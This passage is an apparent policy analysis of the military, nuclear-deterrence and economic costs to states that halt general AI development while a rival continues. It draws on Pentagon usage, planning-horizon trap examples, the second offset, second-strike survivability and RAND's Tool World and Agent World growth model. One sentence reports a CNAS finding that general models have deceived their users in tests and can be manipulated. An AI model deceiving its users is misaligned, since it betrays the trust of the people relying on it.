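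An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, a state with only narrow systems would target at a fifth of the speed of one that had kept its pre-halt models. That would be a serious disadvantage, but the figures are one person's estimate.

The Pentagon has also shown that it can change models quickly. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by moving its work to other companies' models. By September 2026 it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work, and it had finished moving Maven months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A good part of Maven's value must therefore lie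 in its data and software, which a halting state could keep improving. But Emil Michael, the official in charge, also said relying on one model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind the frontier, so he evidently thinks an army with an old model is worse off.

Most military use of general models is less dramatic. The Pentagon's portal for them, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the portal, which is open to its 3 million staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, Fortune). Officials have used the portal to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

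One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where staff couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email. The difference came from rules about access as much as from the models. If other offices are like this one, armies could gain more by using existing models properly than by waiting for better ones.

CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, warns that general models fail in new ways, that enemies can hack and manipulate them, and that they have deceived their users in tests. An army that relied on them for targeting would have to worry about all of these risks, whereas a drone's guidance chip can't be manipulated through conversation.

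Armed forces publish little about how they use AI to design weapons. Evidence from civilian science suggests that narrow models could help with defined problems, such as the shape of a wing, and that general agents would help more with deciding what to build. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 that would bring a century of progress, and the halting states' navies would still be using ships ordered before 2030. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and the rival would still have to build and test the sensors.

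### Planning further ahead than the enemy

Pruet and colleagues also give the strongest military argument for general AI, which concerns planning. They define a planning horizon as the number of decisions ahead that a system can reliably judge, given realistic limits on time, computing and information. They call a move a trap if it looks good at first but turns out badly several decisions later, and the trap depth is the number of decisions it takes to reveal the danger. If only one side can plan beyond the trap depth, it can set traps that the other won't see.

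Suppose a halting state supplies its front by truck, delivering 100 tonnes of shells a day. A railway bridge nearby could carry 150 tonnes. The rival could destroy the bridge but has left it alone. The next four decisions go like this:

1. The halting state switches from trucks to the railway.
2. The rival threatens a distant part of the front.
3. The halting state sends its idle trucks there.
4. The rival destroys the bridge.

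The bridge falls after four days, and the trucks need six more days to return. Over the ten days, the front gets 4 × 150 = 600 tonnes, 400 less than the 1,000 the trucks would have delivered. The halting state's guns get no supplies during those six days, which is when the rival will attack.

A planner that looks one, two or three decisions ahead predicts that the railway will deliver 1,500 tonnes, a gain of 500. A planner that looks four ahead predicts the loss and keeps the trucks. Looking a third decision ahead changes nothing, but looking a fourth ahead changes the result by 900 tonnes. This is why Pruet and colleagues expect sudden jumps in a side's capabilities as its AI improves. A rival with only slightly better AI might gain almost nothing for a year and then start winning.

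The example assumes that the rival knows how the halting state will react, knows when the trucks have left, and can hit the bridge. Suppose each of these steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the railway runs for the full ten days if any of them fails. The trap then works with probability 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, and the halting state gains about 39 tonnes on average by taking the bait. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the trap works 73 per cent of the time and the halting state loses about 156 tonnes on average. The rival therefore needs each step to be about 82 per cent reliable to break even, and a trap with more steps would need each one to be more reliable still. Plans in war are rarely that reliable, because reports arrive late and units act unexpectedly.

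The halting state can also protect itself without seeing the trap. If it keeps 600 tonnes of shells at the front, the guns can keep firing until the trucks return. Armies hold reserves for this reason, but they can't hold reserves of everything, and a rival that plans well would look for whatever is in short supply.

Pruet and colleagues cite no military evidence for the argument, only a paper on how language models solve puzzles and an economics paper on how many steps ahead people think in games. The argument also concerns depth of planning, which isn't the same as generality. A chess program plans much further ahead than any person but can only play chess. A narrow logistics planner could easily have found the trap above if someone had given it data on the bridge, the trucks and the distant threat. A general agent might be better at recognising that all three belong to the same problem,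 particularly when one of them is a political crisis or a cyberattack that no logistics planner has data on.

Planning further ahead also takes much more computing. If each side has ten plausible choices at every decision, looking d decisions ahead means examining 10^d sequences, so a thousand times as much computing extends the plan by only three decisions. A better model can do more with the same computing by ignoring bad choices early. A rival that keeps training new models would have this advantage over halting states with old ones.

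### Learning to use what you have

Many people who have worked in defence think the quality of the AI matters less than how well an army uses it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how forces assimilate it. He compared an army that can't do this to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Scharre told Rodriguez that in past military revolutions, having a technology first, or having the best version, mattered less than working out how to use it. He thinks the US and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, and notes that AI makes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

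Maven's history supports the view that militaries absorb AI slowly. The Pentagon started the project in 2017. The 18th Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the test didn't go especially well. The system became central to the corps's targeting by 2022, had 20,000 users across the military by 2025, and reached every combatant command by early 2026. If a rival's army took as long to absorb each new generation of AI, the halting states would have years to respond.

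Scharre's account of the war in the Black Sea shows that a weaker side can do a lot with cheap weapons and a good idea. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. This made Russia's fleet largely useless, and Ukraine did not need general AI to do it.

However, general agents might make adoption faster. The data that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want is scattered across slides and spreadsheets, which a general model can read. It can also write the software that connects two old systems, which used to take a team of contractors. It can't grant itself access to the data, and it can't build a shell factory or train a brigade. Halting states could do much of the reading and connecting with models built before the halt, while a state with only narrow tools would still need contractors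 to connect its systems.

Scharre also expects warfare to change over several decades, as swarms of drones start to coordinate faster than people can follow. He was speaking in October 2025, before general agents could do days of software work by themselves. If the rival's agents can design and test new tactics in simulation every night, its army may learn faster than past armies did, though its soldiers would still have to practise the new tactics.

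### The second offset

In the 1970s the United States faced a large military disadvantage and made up for it with different technology. The Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO did. In the 1950s the US had relied on nuclear weapons to balance Soviet numbers, but by the 1970s the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal too. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, invested in precision weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that could find tanks far behind the front. People later called this the second offset strategy.

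If a weapon hits with probability p, destroying N tanks takes about N/p shots. Raising p from 5 per cent to 50 per cent cuts the number of shots by a factor of ten, so the Soviet Union would have needed ten times as many tanks to restore the balance. It couldn't have built them quickly, and American satellites would have seen them.

The US also had evidence that the weapons worked. American aircraft had attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times over several years without bringing it down. In May 1972 a single raid with laser-guided bombs put it out of use. In the early 1980s, engineers at a range in New Mexico tested missiles that released small homing weapons over tanks. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that the new conventional weapons were becoming nearly as effective as nuclear ones. But the US never fought the Soviet army with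 them. It used them on a large scale in 1991, against the much weaker army of Iraq.

Halting states could copy parts of this. Guided drones improve the odds of a hit in the same way, roughly three- to fivefold if the Ukrainian figures are right, and a defender could build millions of them. To take territory, a rival would still need tanks, ships and landing craft, which are large and slow however good the software directing them.

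But in one important respect the halting states would be in the Soviet position. The US made up for smaller numbers with better electronics, which improved through the 1980s faster than Soviet industry could match. In a halt, the rival's technology would keep improving, and the halting states would have to make up for it with numbers, narrow tools and older models. They would also have to keep adapting, because the rival's AI agents might find a way around a drone's guidance in weeks, whereas a tank design lasts for decades.

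The halting states would also find it harder to know whether the offset was working. As Scharre told Rodriguez, a government can count an enemy's aircraft and tanks, but it can't easily tell whose swarming software is better without fighting. The halting states might be losing their advantage without knowing it, or the rival might attack because it overestimated its own AI. Nuclear weapons would make such a mistake less likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge conventional lead from AGI wouldn't make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed peer. A halting state without nuclear weapons would have to rely on forces that the rival can see and count, such as missiles, mines and many drones.

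## Would nuclear weapons limit what a rival could gain?

Fearon's argument depends on second-strike deterrence. A state has a second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities with its surviving weapons. Hardly any gain is worth losing those cities, so other states can't safely invade it, however far behind it is in wealth, science or conventional arms. Fearon's example, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population but is quite secure against invasion. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the US and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power. They still can't make it do much that it strongly opposes.

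A halting state with nuclear weapons would therefore not need to match its rival. Its AI could be years behind as long as enough of its warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state defending its own territory will usually accept more risk than a state trying to take it. The outcome is harder to predict over a place like Taiwan, which both sides may care about a great deal.

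### What the rival would have to achieve

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away a second strike. The rival could destroy all the weapons before they launch, cut the leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever does launch.

The rival must find the weapons before it can destroy them. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-pitched sound travels far through it, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which move between hiding places in tunnels and under bridges or camouflage netting. Silos stay in one place, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, and the defender may launch its missiles before the attack lands.

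Cutting off a rival's leaders may not prevent nuclear retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed.

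Intercepting missiles is even harder, because the defence has less than 30 minutes to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell them apart from decoys. Winter-Levy says the US is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but couldn't stop Russia's.

Suppose a halting state has 4 submarines at sea and 60 missile trucks, and the rival has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one in time. Its chance of destroying all 64 is 0.99^64, or about 53 per cent. If its chance against each one rises to 99.9 per cent, it still has about a 1 in 16 chance of missing at least one, and one surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads.

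This treats each hunt as independent, which makes the halting state look safer than it is. A sensor that can detect one submarine can probably detect others of the same class, so the rival might find all of them or none. But nobody could know which in advance, because the rival can't rehearse the attack on real submarines, and a practice attack on a real command network might look like the start of a war.

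The rival might also settle for less than complete success. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists think the prospect of losing even two would deter any sane leader. A halting state can't be sure how much damage its rival would tolerate, so it would want far more than two warheads to get through.

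### A century of undersea research in ten years

Pruet and colleagues chose undersea sensing for their thought experiment because the US, Britain, France and Russia all rely heavily on hidden submarines. The US is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Each should last 42 years, so if the last one enters service in about 2040, it should retire in about 2082.

In the scenario where research goes ten times faster from 2030, science in 2040 reaches the level otherwise expected in 2130, about fifty years beyond the most advanced science the last submarine was expected to face. More generally, if research goes k times faster from 2030, the science otherwise expected in 2082 arrives in 2030 + 52/k.

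| Speed of research | Year the science reaches the 2082 level | Age of the last submarine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2035 | not yet in service |
| 5 times | 2040 | new |
| 3 times | 2047 | 7 years |
| 2 times | 2056 | 16 years |

Even a doubling would therefore be serious for ships that take so long to build and stay in service for decades. But some of the scenario's assumptions are much safer than others.

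It assumes that AI can speed up this kind of research tenfold. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 would also be a tenfold speedup. If half of the research time goes to building sensors and testing them at sea, and AI can't shorten that half, then by Amdahl's law research can at most double in speed.

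Expecting submarines to become easy to detect means assuming that a good method exists and that science will find it. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance. To detect it from ten times as far away, a sensor must be a thousand times as sensitive and must also filter out a thousand times as much natural noise relative to the signal. Better superconductors might make very sensitive detectors practical at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows promise in the search for such superconductors, but in February 2026 they knew of no confirmed breakthrough. A century of research might also show that the ocean is too noisy.

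The argument that a rival could use general AI to find nuclear-armed submarines assumes that it can turn the science into equipment. Covering the oceans could take millions of sensors, some in waters where the halting state can sabotage them. The rival would need factories and ships to make and place the sensors, and the halting state would probably notice.

The scenario also assumes that the submarines stay the same, but engineers can refit them and navies can change where they patrol. Fearon relays a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the US could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. The halting states would also have trucks, bombers or silos that the rival would need to destroy at the same moment. The scenario is a good reason not to rely on submarines alone, but it falls far short of showing that a rival could disarm the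 US by 2040.

### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the US to reach superintelligence first, thinks a lead of a couple of years would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would cross borders to sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

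His main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, and says defences stopped "99%" of them. If a state fired 1,000 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let ten through. The drones and robot factories he describes might do better, but they depend on superintelligence and an industrial boom, and he doesn't say how a rival would know that the drones had found every weapon.

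*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make missile defence affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI does most of the engineering and cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while the lagging state still pays $1 million for a missile, the lagging state must spend ten times as much as the leader. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites to search for submarine wakes and missile trucks. Pimpale thinks costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s.

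Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. At two rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, including materials and welding, by a factor of three to five. Pimpale replies that many of these are really engineering costs. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

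The halting state could also respond to cheap interceptors with cheap decoys. Suppose it adds ten $10,000 decoys to each missile, and the rival can't tell them from the warhead. The rival then needs eleven interceptors, costing $1.1 million, to stop a missile and decoys that cost the same amount. Interceptors in orbit might hit the missile in its first few minutes, before it releases the decoys. But only the few that happened to be overhead could reach it in time, which is partly why Pimpale's plan needs so many.

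### Hiding with older technology

The leading sceptic about finding hidden weapons is Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two reasons why better computers can't reliably remove uncertainty in war. First, the data may be wrong. An enemy may have planted it, and to decide which data to ignore, analysts need a theory that they can't get from the data itself. Second, although each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield, the computation needed to combine all the data can grow faster than computing power, until the answer arrives too late to use.

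Lin, who admires the book, notes that this mathematical result covers the worst case. Many real battlefields may be easier, and a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer quickly. That would be good enough for most military work, but not for a disarming strike, where a plan guaranteed to be at least half as good as the best one could miss half of the submarines. The defender can also try to make its own case harder by adding decoys and false signals. Geist therefore expects AI to help deterrence survive by acting as a "fog of war machine", a phrase that Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* highlights.

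Many of the countermeasures that Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe are strikingly simple.

| What the rival attempts | What the halting state can do | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding submarines | Play recordings of submarines underwater, guard patrol areas, jam sensors | Ordinary engineering, narrow AI for sonar |
| Finding missile trucks | Cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks and more launchers, drive faster | Ordinary engineering |
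| Hacking command systems | Isolate networks, keep random codes on paper, give standing orders | Strict procedures, plus pre-halt models to check software |
| Intercepting missiles | Add decoys, use missiles that manoeuvre, deliver some warheads by underwater drone | Missile engineering, narrow AI for guidance |

None of this requires new general AI. Narrow AI would be especially useful for testing decoys. A halting state could train an image model to distinguish its real trucks from its dummies, then keep improving the dummies until the model could no longer tell them apart. It knows its own trucks much better than the rival does, which Lin considers an important advantage for the defender. But a rival's newer AI might detect a difference that the halting state's model missed, such as the way tired soldiers drive a truck they know is empty. Dummies would work best alongside measures that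 don't rely on deception, such as deeper tunnels and more launchers.

The halting state also has to act in time. Winter-Levy says the crucial comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. The halting state would probably notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but it might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing the satellite pictures it already had. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy tracked them better than people commonly realise, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

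A halting state can put up netting within weeks but needs a decade or more to build a new submarine, so it would have to start the slow projects while it was still ahead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the size of the gap in capabilities matters, not who reaches superintelligence first. In a long halt, the gap keeps growing. Deterrence looks fairly safe against a rival whose agents are a few years better, because the rival would still have to build and hide an enormous amount of hardware. Nobody can say the same with much confidence about a rival that has had superintelligence for a decade. Fearon concedes that he wouldn't know what to do if AI could control the minds of generals and leaders.

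### What leaders would believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what would happen if the US alone acquired AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. They think it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because the US would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. But they worry that other governments might still believe one is possible and start a war to prevent it.

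They suggest that the leading state could calm its rivals by credibly promising not to threaten their survival. A rival that led during a halt could make the same promise, but their own analysis shows why halting states shouldn't rely on it. A state might give up almost anything now to look peaceful if it expected to dominate the world later. It might also promise sincerely, then change its mind or come under a new leader once it had the power to break the promise.

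Halting states would do better to rely on their own forces. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for the US. It prioritizes resilience and countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, but doesn't propose restricting AI progress.

Some ways of protecting a second strike are dangerous. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers or machines decide whether to launch. Horowitz (2026) finds that, so far, nuclear states that are more confident in their second strike seem less likely to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. This is another reason for a halting state to harden its forces before it becomes frightened.

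### Giving up germ weapons in 1969

The US has given up one class of weapon partly because another class met the need. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the US had spent more than 25 years developing and had tested over large areas of the Pacific. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines.

US officials had several reasons to give up germ weapons. The weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, so commanders had little use for them. They are also cheap, so perfecting them might have shown poorer countries how to threaten the US. But the nuclear arsenal made the decision much easier, because the US didn't need germ weapons to deter a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the US would answer such an attack with nuclear weapons.

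The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments didn't grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The US had kept to the halt for almost two decades while its main rival broke it. The US lost very little, because the Soviet Union couldn't use these weapons against it or its troops without risking nuclear retaliation.

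Halting states would in some ways be in the same position as the United States after Nixon gave up germ weapons. They would keep defensive tools and rely on nuclear weapons to deter a rival's worst uses of AI. But the Soviet germ programme never threatened the nuclear deterrent that made Nixon's decision safe, because germ weapons couldn't find a submarine or intercept a missile. A rival's general AI might threaten the halting states' deterrent. The Soviet Union also gained almost nothing from its germ weapons in peacetime, while a rival's AI could make it richer every year.

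### Where deterrence doesn't reach

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the states that might join a halt, such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, are not among them. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, but they would have to trust that ally to risk its own cities for them, and a rival with a growing lead might test that trust. States without such an ally could build their own weapons, but that would create new dangers and break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost all of them have signed.

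A halting state with nuclear weapons couldn't credibly threaten to destroy a city over a stolen aircraft design or a hacked bank. The rival could also seize a remote island and bet that nobody would start a nuclear war to get it back. Fearon thinks AI might help an early adopter take marginal territory this way. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but they still fought for four days in May 2025.

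Winter-Levy points out that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record of forcing nuclear states to give up things they care about. A rival with much better AI might get better results, particularly if it worked slowly and hid its involvement. Fearon worries more about propaganda that makes citizens distrust everything, and about terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. A government can't use nuclear threats to deter an attacker it can't identify.

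Nuclear weapons also can't keep an economy competitive or a government popular. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without being invaded, even though it had roughly 30,000 warheads.

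## How much economic growth would halting states give up?

A rival that couldn't invade the halting states might still outgrow them. Pruet and colleagues write that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. People developed it for trade, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. A faster-growing rival could also afford more of the sensors and interceptors that might threaten a nuclear deterrent.

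*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from RAND, gives the most direct estimate of the loss. It compares two hypothetical economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can replace any worker or researcher, and firms can run as many copies as their computers allow. Sytsma wanted to quantify the debate between Tegmark, who favours controllable tools, and Gwern, who argues that agents outperform them. He presents the two worlds as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

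### Tool World and Agent World

In both worlds, output depends on capital, workers and technology. The equation for Tool World is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Y is the year's GDP. K is the stock of capital, such as factories and trucks, and L is the number of human workers. A is the level of technology, which determines how much each worker can do. With the conventional exponents used here, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.35 per cent, and 1 per cent more workers raises it by about 0.65 per cent.

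In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. If a rival had agents equivalent to one extra worker for every employed person, its effective workforce would double and its output would rise by 57 per cent, because 2^0.65 is 1.57. With ten extra workers per employed person, it would produce 4.8 times as much. Output grows more slowly than the workforce because the new workers share the existing factories, though a richer country can soon build more.

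The number of agents depends on computing hardware. Agent World spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP on hardware each year, and the price falls by 15 per cent a year, so a dollar buys 26 times as much hardware in 2045 as in 2025. Agents can also start to replicate themselves in some year between 2026 and 2030, which Sytsma represents by letting each unit of hardware run more agents as the price falls. A dollar buys about 36 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025 in the weakest version, and about 670 times as many in the strongest, because each unit of hardware then also runs 26 times as many agents.

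AI also speeds up research, which improves technology:

new ideas per year = λ × R × A^0.45

R is the amount of research effort, and λ is a constant set so that technology grows by 0.9 per cent in 2025. Because the exponent on A is less than 1, the growth rate of technology falls over time unless R keeps rising. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10 and 90 per cent more productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 people, and the number of AI researchers can rise as fast as hardware allows.

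Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from their ranges. Both worlds began 2025 with the same GDP, capital, population and technology.

| Economy | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

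Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster at the median. By 2045 its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large. Sytsma elsewhere rounds this to "three times" and "nearly four times".

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2 per cent of the runs, though only by about 0.1 points a year. In these runs, Agent World had inefficient agents and little hardware to run them on. Sytsma's equation for Agent World also leaves out any boost human researchers get from AI tools, so an Agent World with very few agents can produce less research than Tool World.

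### A few very fast runs

If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 5.8 per cent a year while the other grows by 2.0 per cent, the first will be (1.058/1.020)^20, or about 2.1 times, as large as the second after 20 years. At the median rates, it will be about 1.7 times as large. Both figures are well below 3.6.

A minority of very fast runs accounts for the difference. In some, Agent World's GDP in 2045 was several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. If one run in a thousand had a GDP ratio of 1,000, that run alone would add one point to the average ratio.

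Sytsma doesn't give the full list of results, but a made-up example comes close to his averages. Suppose Agent World grows 2.6 percentage points faster in 92 per cent of runs and 17.6 points faster in the other 8 per cent. The median gap is then 2.6 points and the average is 3.8, as he found. The average GDP ratio is about 3.5, but it is only 1.7 in 92 per cent of the runs.

If the model is right, a halting state limited to tools should therefore expect its economy to end up about 60 per cent as large as it would have been with agents. This loss is serious, but much smaller than the headline figure implies. The state would also face a small chance of a far greater loss.

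The starting size of the rival's economy matters too. If the US and China both halted, most other possible rivals would start with much smaller economies. The table assumes that the halting states' economies grow by 2 per cent a year.

| Rival's extra growth per year | Rival's relative GDP after 20 years, from an equal start | Time to catch a coalition ten times its size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 points | 1.7 times | 91 years |
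| 3.8 points | 2.1 times | 63 years |
| 10 points | 6.5 times | 25 years |
| 17.6 points | 24 times | 14 years |

A small rival with typical growth from agents would take most of a century to catch up with such a coalition. If the US halted alone and China carried on, their economies would start much closer in size, and even the median gap would matter within 20 years. Suppose the two economies began at the same size and China spent 3 per cent of its GDP on defence. After 20 years at the median gap, the US would have to spend 5 per cent of its GDP to match China's budget. If China's economy had become 3.6 times as large as that of the US, the US would have to spend almost 11 per cent. The Soviet Union spent a much larger share of its output on defence than the US did, and this was a heavy burden on its economy.

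The loss would also come late. In most runs, Agent World took 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead. Growth rose only slightly while agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. By 2045, economies where they made up more than 90 per cent were growing much faster, although Sytsma's account gives the difference as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year in different places. A ten-year halt might therefore reduce growth only slightly while it lasted. But a government that waited for signs of falling behind in economic statistics might not see much until the rival was about to accelerate.

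### What would make the loss worthwhile?

Sytsma also calculates how valuable Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output up to 2045. He discounts future output by 8 per cent a year. A planner who didn't mind risk much would need benefits worth 2.8 times the GDP of 2025. A very cautious planner would need only 1.2 times, because they would give less weight to the few runs in which agents produce enormous wealth. If the growth gap lasted beyond 2045, the required benefits would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

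Anyone who thinks that agents might cause human extinction would consider this a small sacrifice. But Sytsma compares a world with agents to one without them, and a halting state can't choose what its rival does. It would give up the growth and still live alongside the rival's agents, so it might get only some of the safety of a world without agents.

### How far to trust the estimate

The model's assumptions largely determine that Agent World grows faster than Tool World. Sytsma calls this result "unsurprising" because he defined Tool World as an economy whose human population limits its growth. The simulations are useful for estimating the size of the gap, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

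Several assumptions favour the rival: its agents are safe and do what their owners want, people who lose their jobs don't riot or strike, and electricity supply doesn't limit the agents. Another is that an agent can replace a person in any job, though Sytsma acknowledges that studies suggest current AI mostly complements people. If each project still needed some human work, the limited supply of people would slow Agent World down too.

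Other assumptions favour the halting states. Sytsma cites an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in an average day's work. Even the most efficient agents in his model need about 400 times that much, so a rival with better software could run far more agents than he allows. He also keeps each agent's productivity fixed within a run, although AI already helps companies build better AI.

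The results are extremely sensitive to how well agents organise research. Agents might do this better than people, or they might get in each other's way, so Sytsma lets the exponent on A move by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over. A change of 0.01 can shift the growth gap by nearly a percentage point a year, and a change of 0.03 can shift it by as much as three. He calls the 0.03 range "pure speculation".

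The estimate for tools looks too low. They add only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, or about 3 per cent to GDP by 2045, because in this model they help only researchers. A program that let nurses see more patients or drivers deliver more parcels would add nothing to the model's estimate. Sytsma cites evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 per cent across a range of occupations, but he uses it only to set the boost for researchers.

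If tools made every worker 14 per cent more productive by 2045, output would rise by 9 per cent under his own equation. If they made every worker 60 per cent more productive, output would rise by 36 per cent. Most jobs include tasks that current tools can't help with, so the true figure might be near the bottom of this range or below it, but even a 9 per cent gain would be three times the gain he assigns to Tool World. The rival's workers could use the same tools, though the tools would matter less to the rival as agents did more of its work.

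Other forecasts vary even more. Sytsma notes that his estimate of 0.2 points is close to one by the economist Daron Acemoglu. At the other extreme, Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, or about 26 per cent growth a year. This would happen if AGI needed only 2,500 times as much training compute as the largest models so far.

The model also leaves out any interaction between the two worlds. Sytsma says he can't tell whether a country with many agents would sell its services to others, or whether those left behind would catch up by importing its technology. Halting states could probably read many of the rival's scientific papers, copy some of its products and buy its cheap goods. That would make their people richer than the model implies, but it would also make them depend on a rival that could stop selling whenever it wanted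 something from them.

### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Sytsma assumes that firms start using AI agents as soon as they can afford the hardware. Many scholars of technology expect adoption to take decades, and some think it determines which countries become powerful.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country leads by spreading new technologies through its whole economy, even if somebody else invents them. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) discusses his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which draws on the history of Britain, the US, Germany and Japan. German firms dominated the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but Ding thinks the US became the leading economy because it trained large numbers of engineers who could use machine tools in many industries. A century later, Japan excelled at making memory chips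 and consumer electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies the theory to AI. In it, Ding criticises American security officials for preparing for a sprint to AGI rather than an "AI diffusion marathon". *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that countries should subtract the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption when they count their benefits. A halting state could do well by that standard if the rival's newest agents kept causing expensive accidents.

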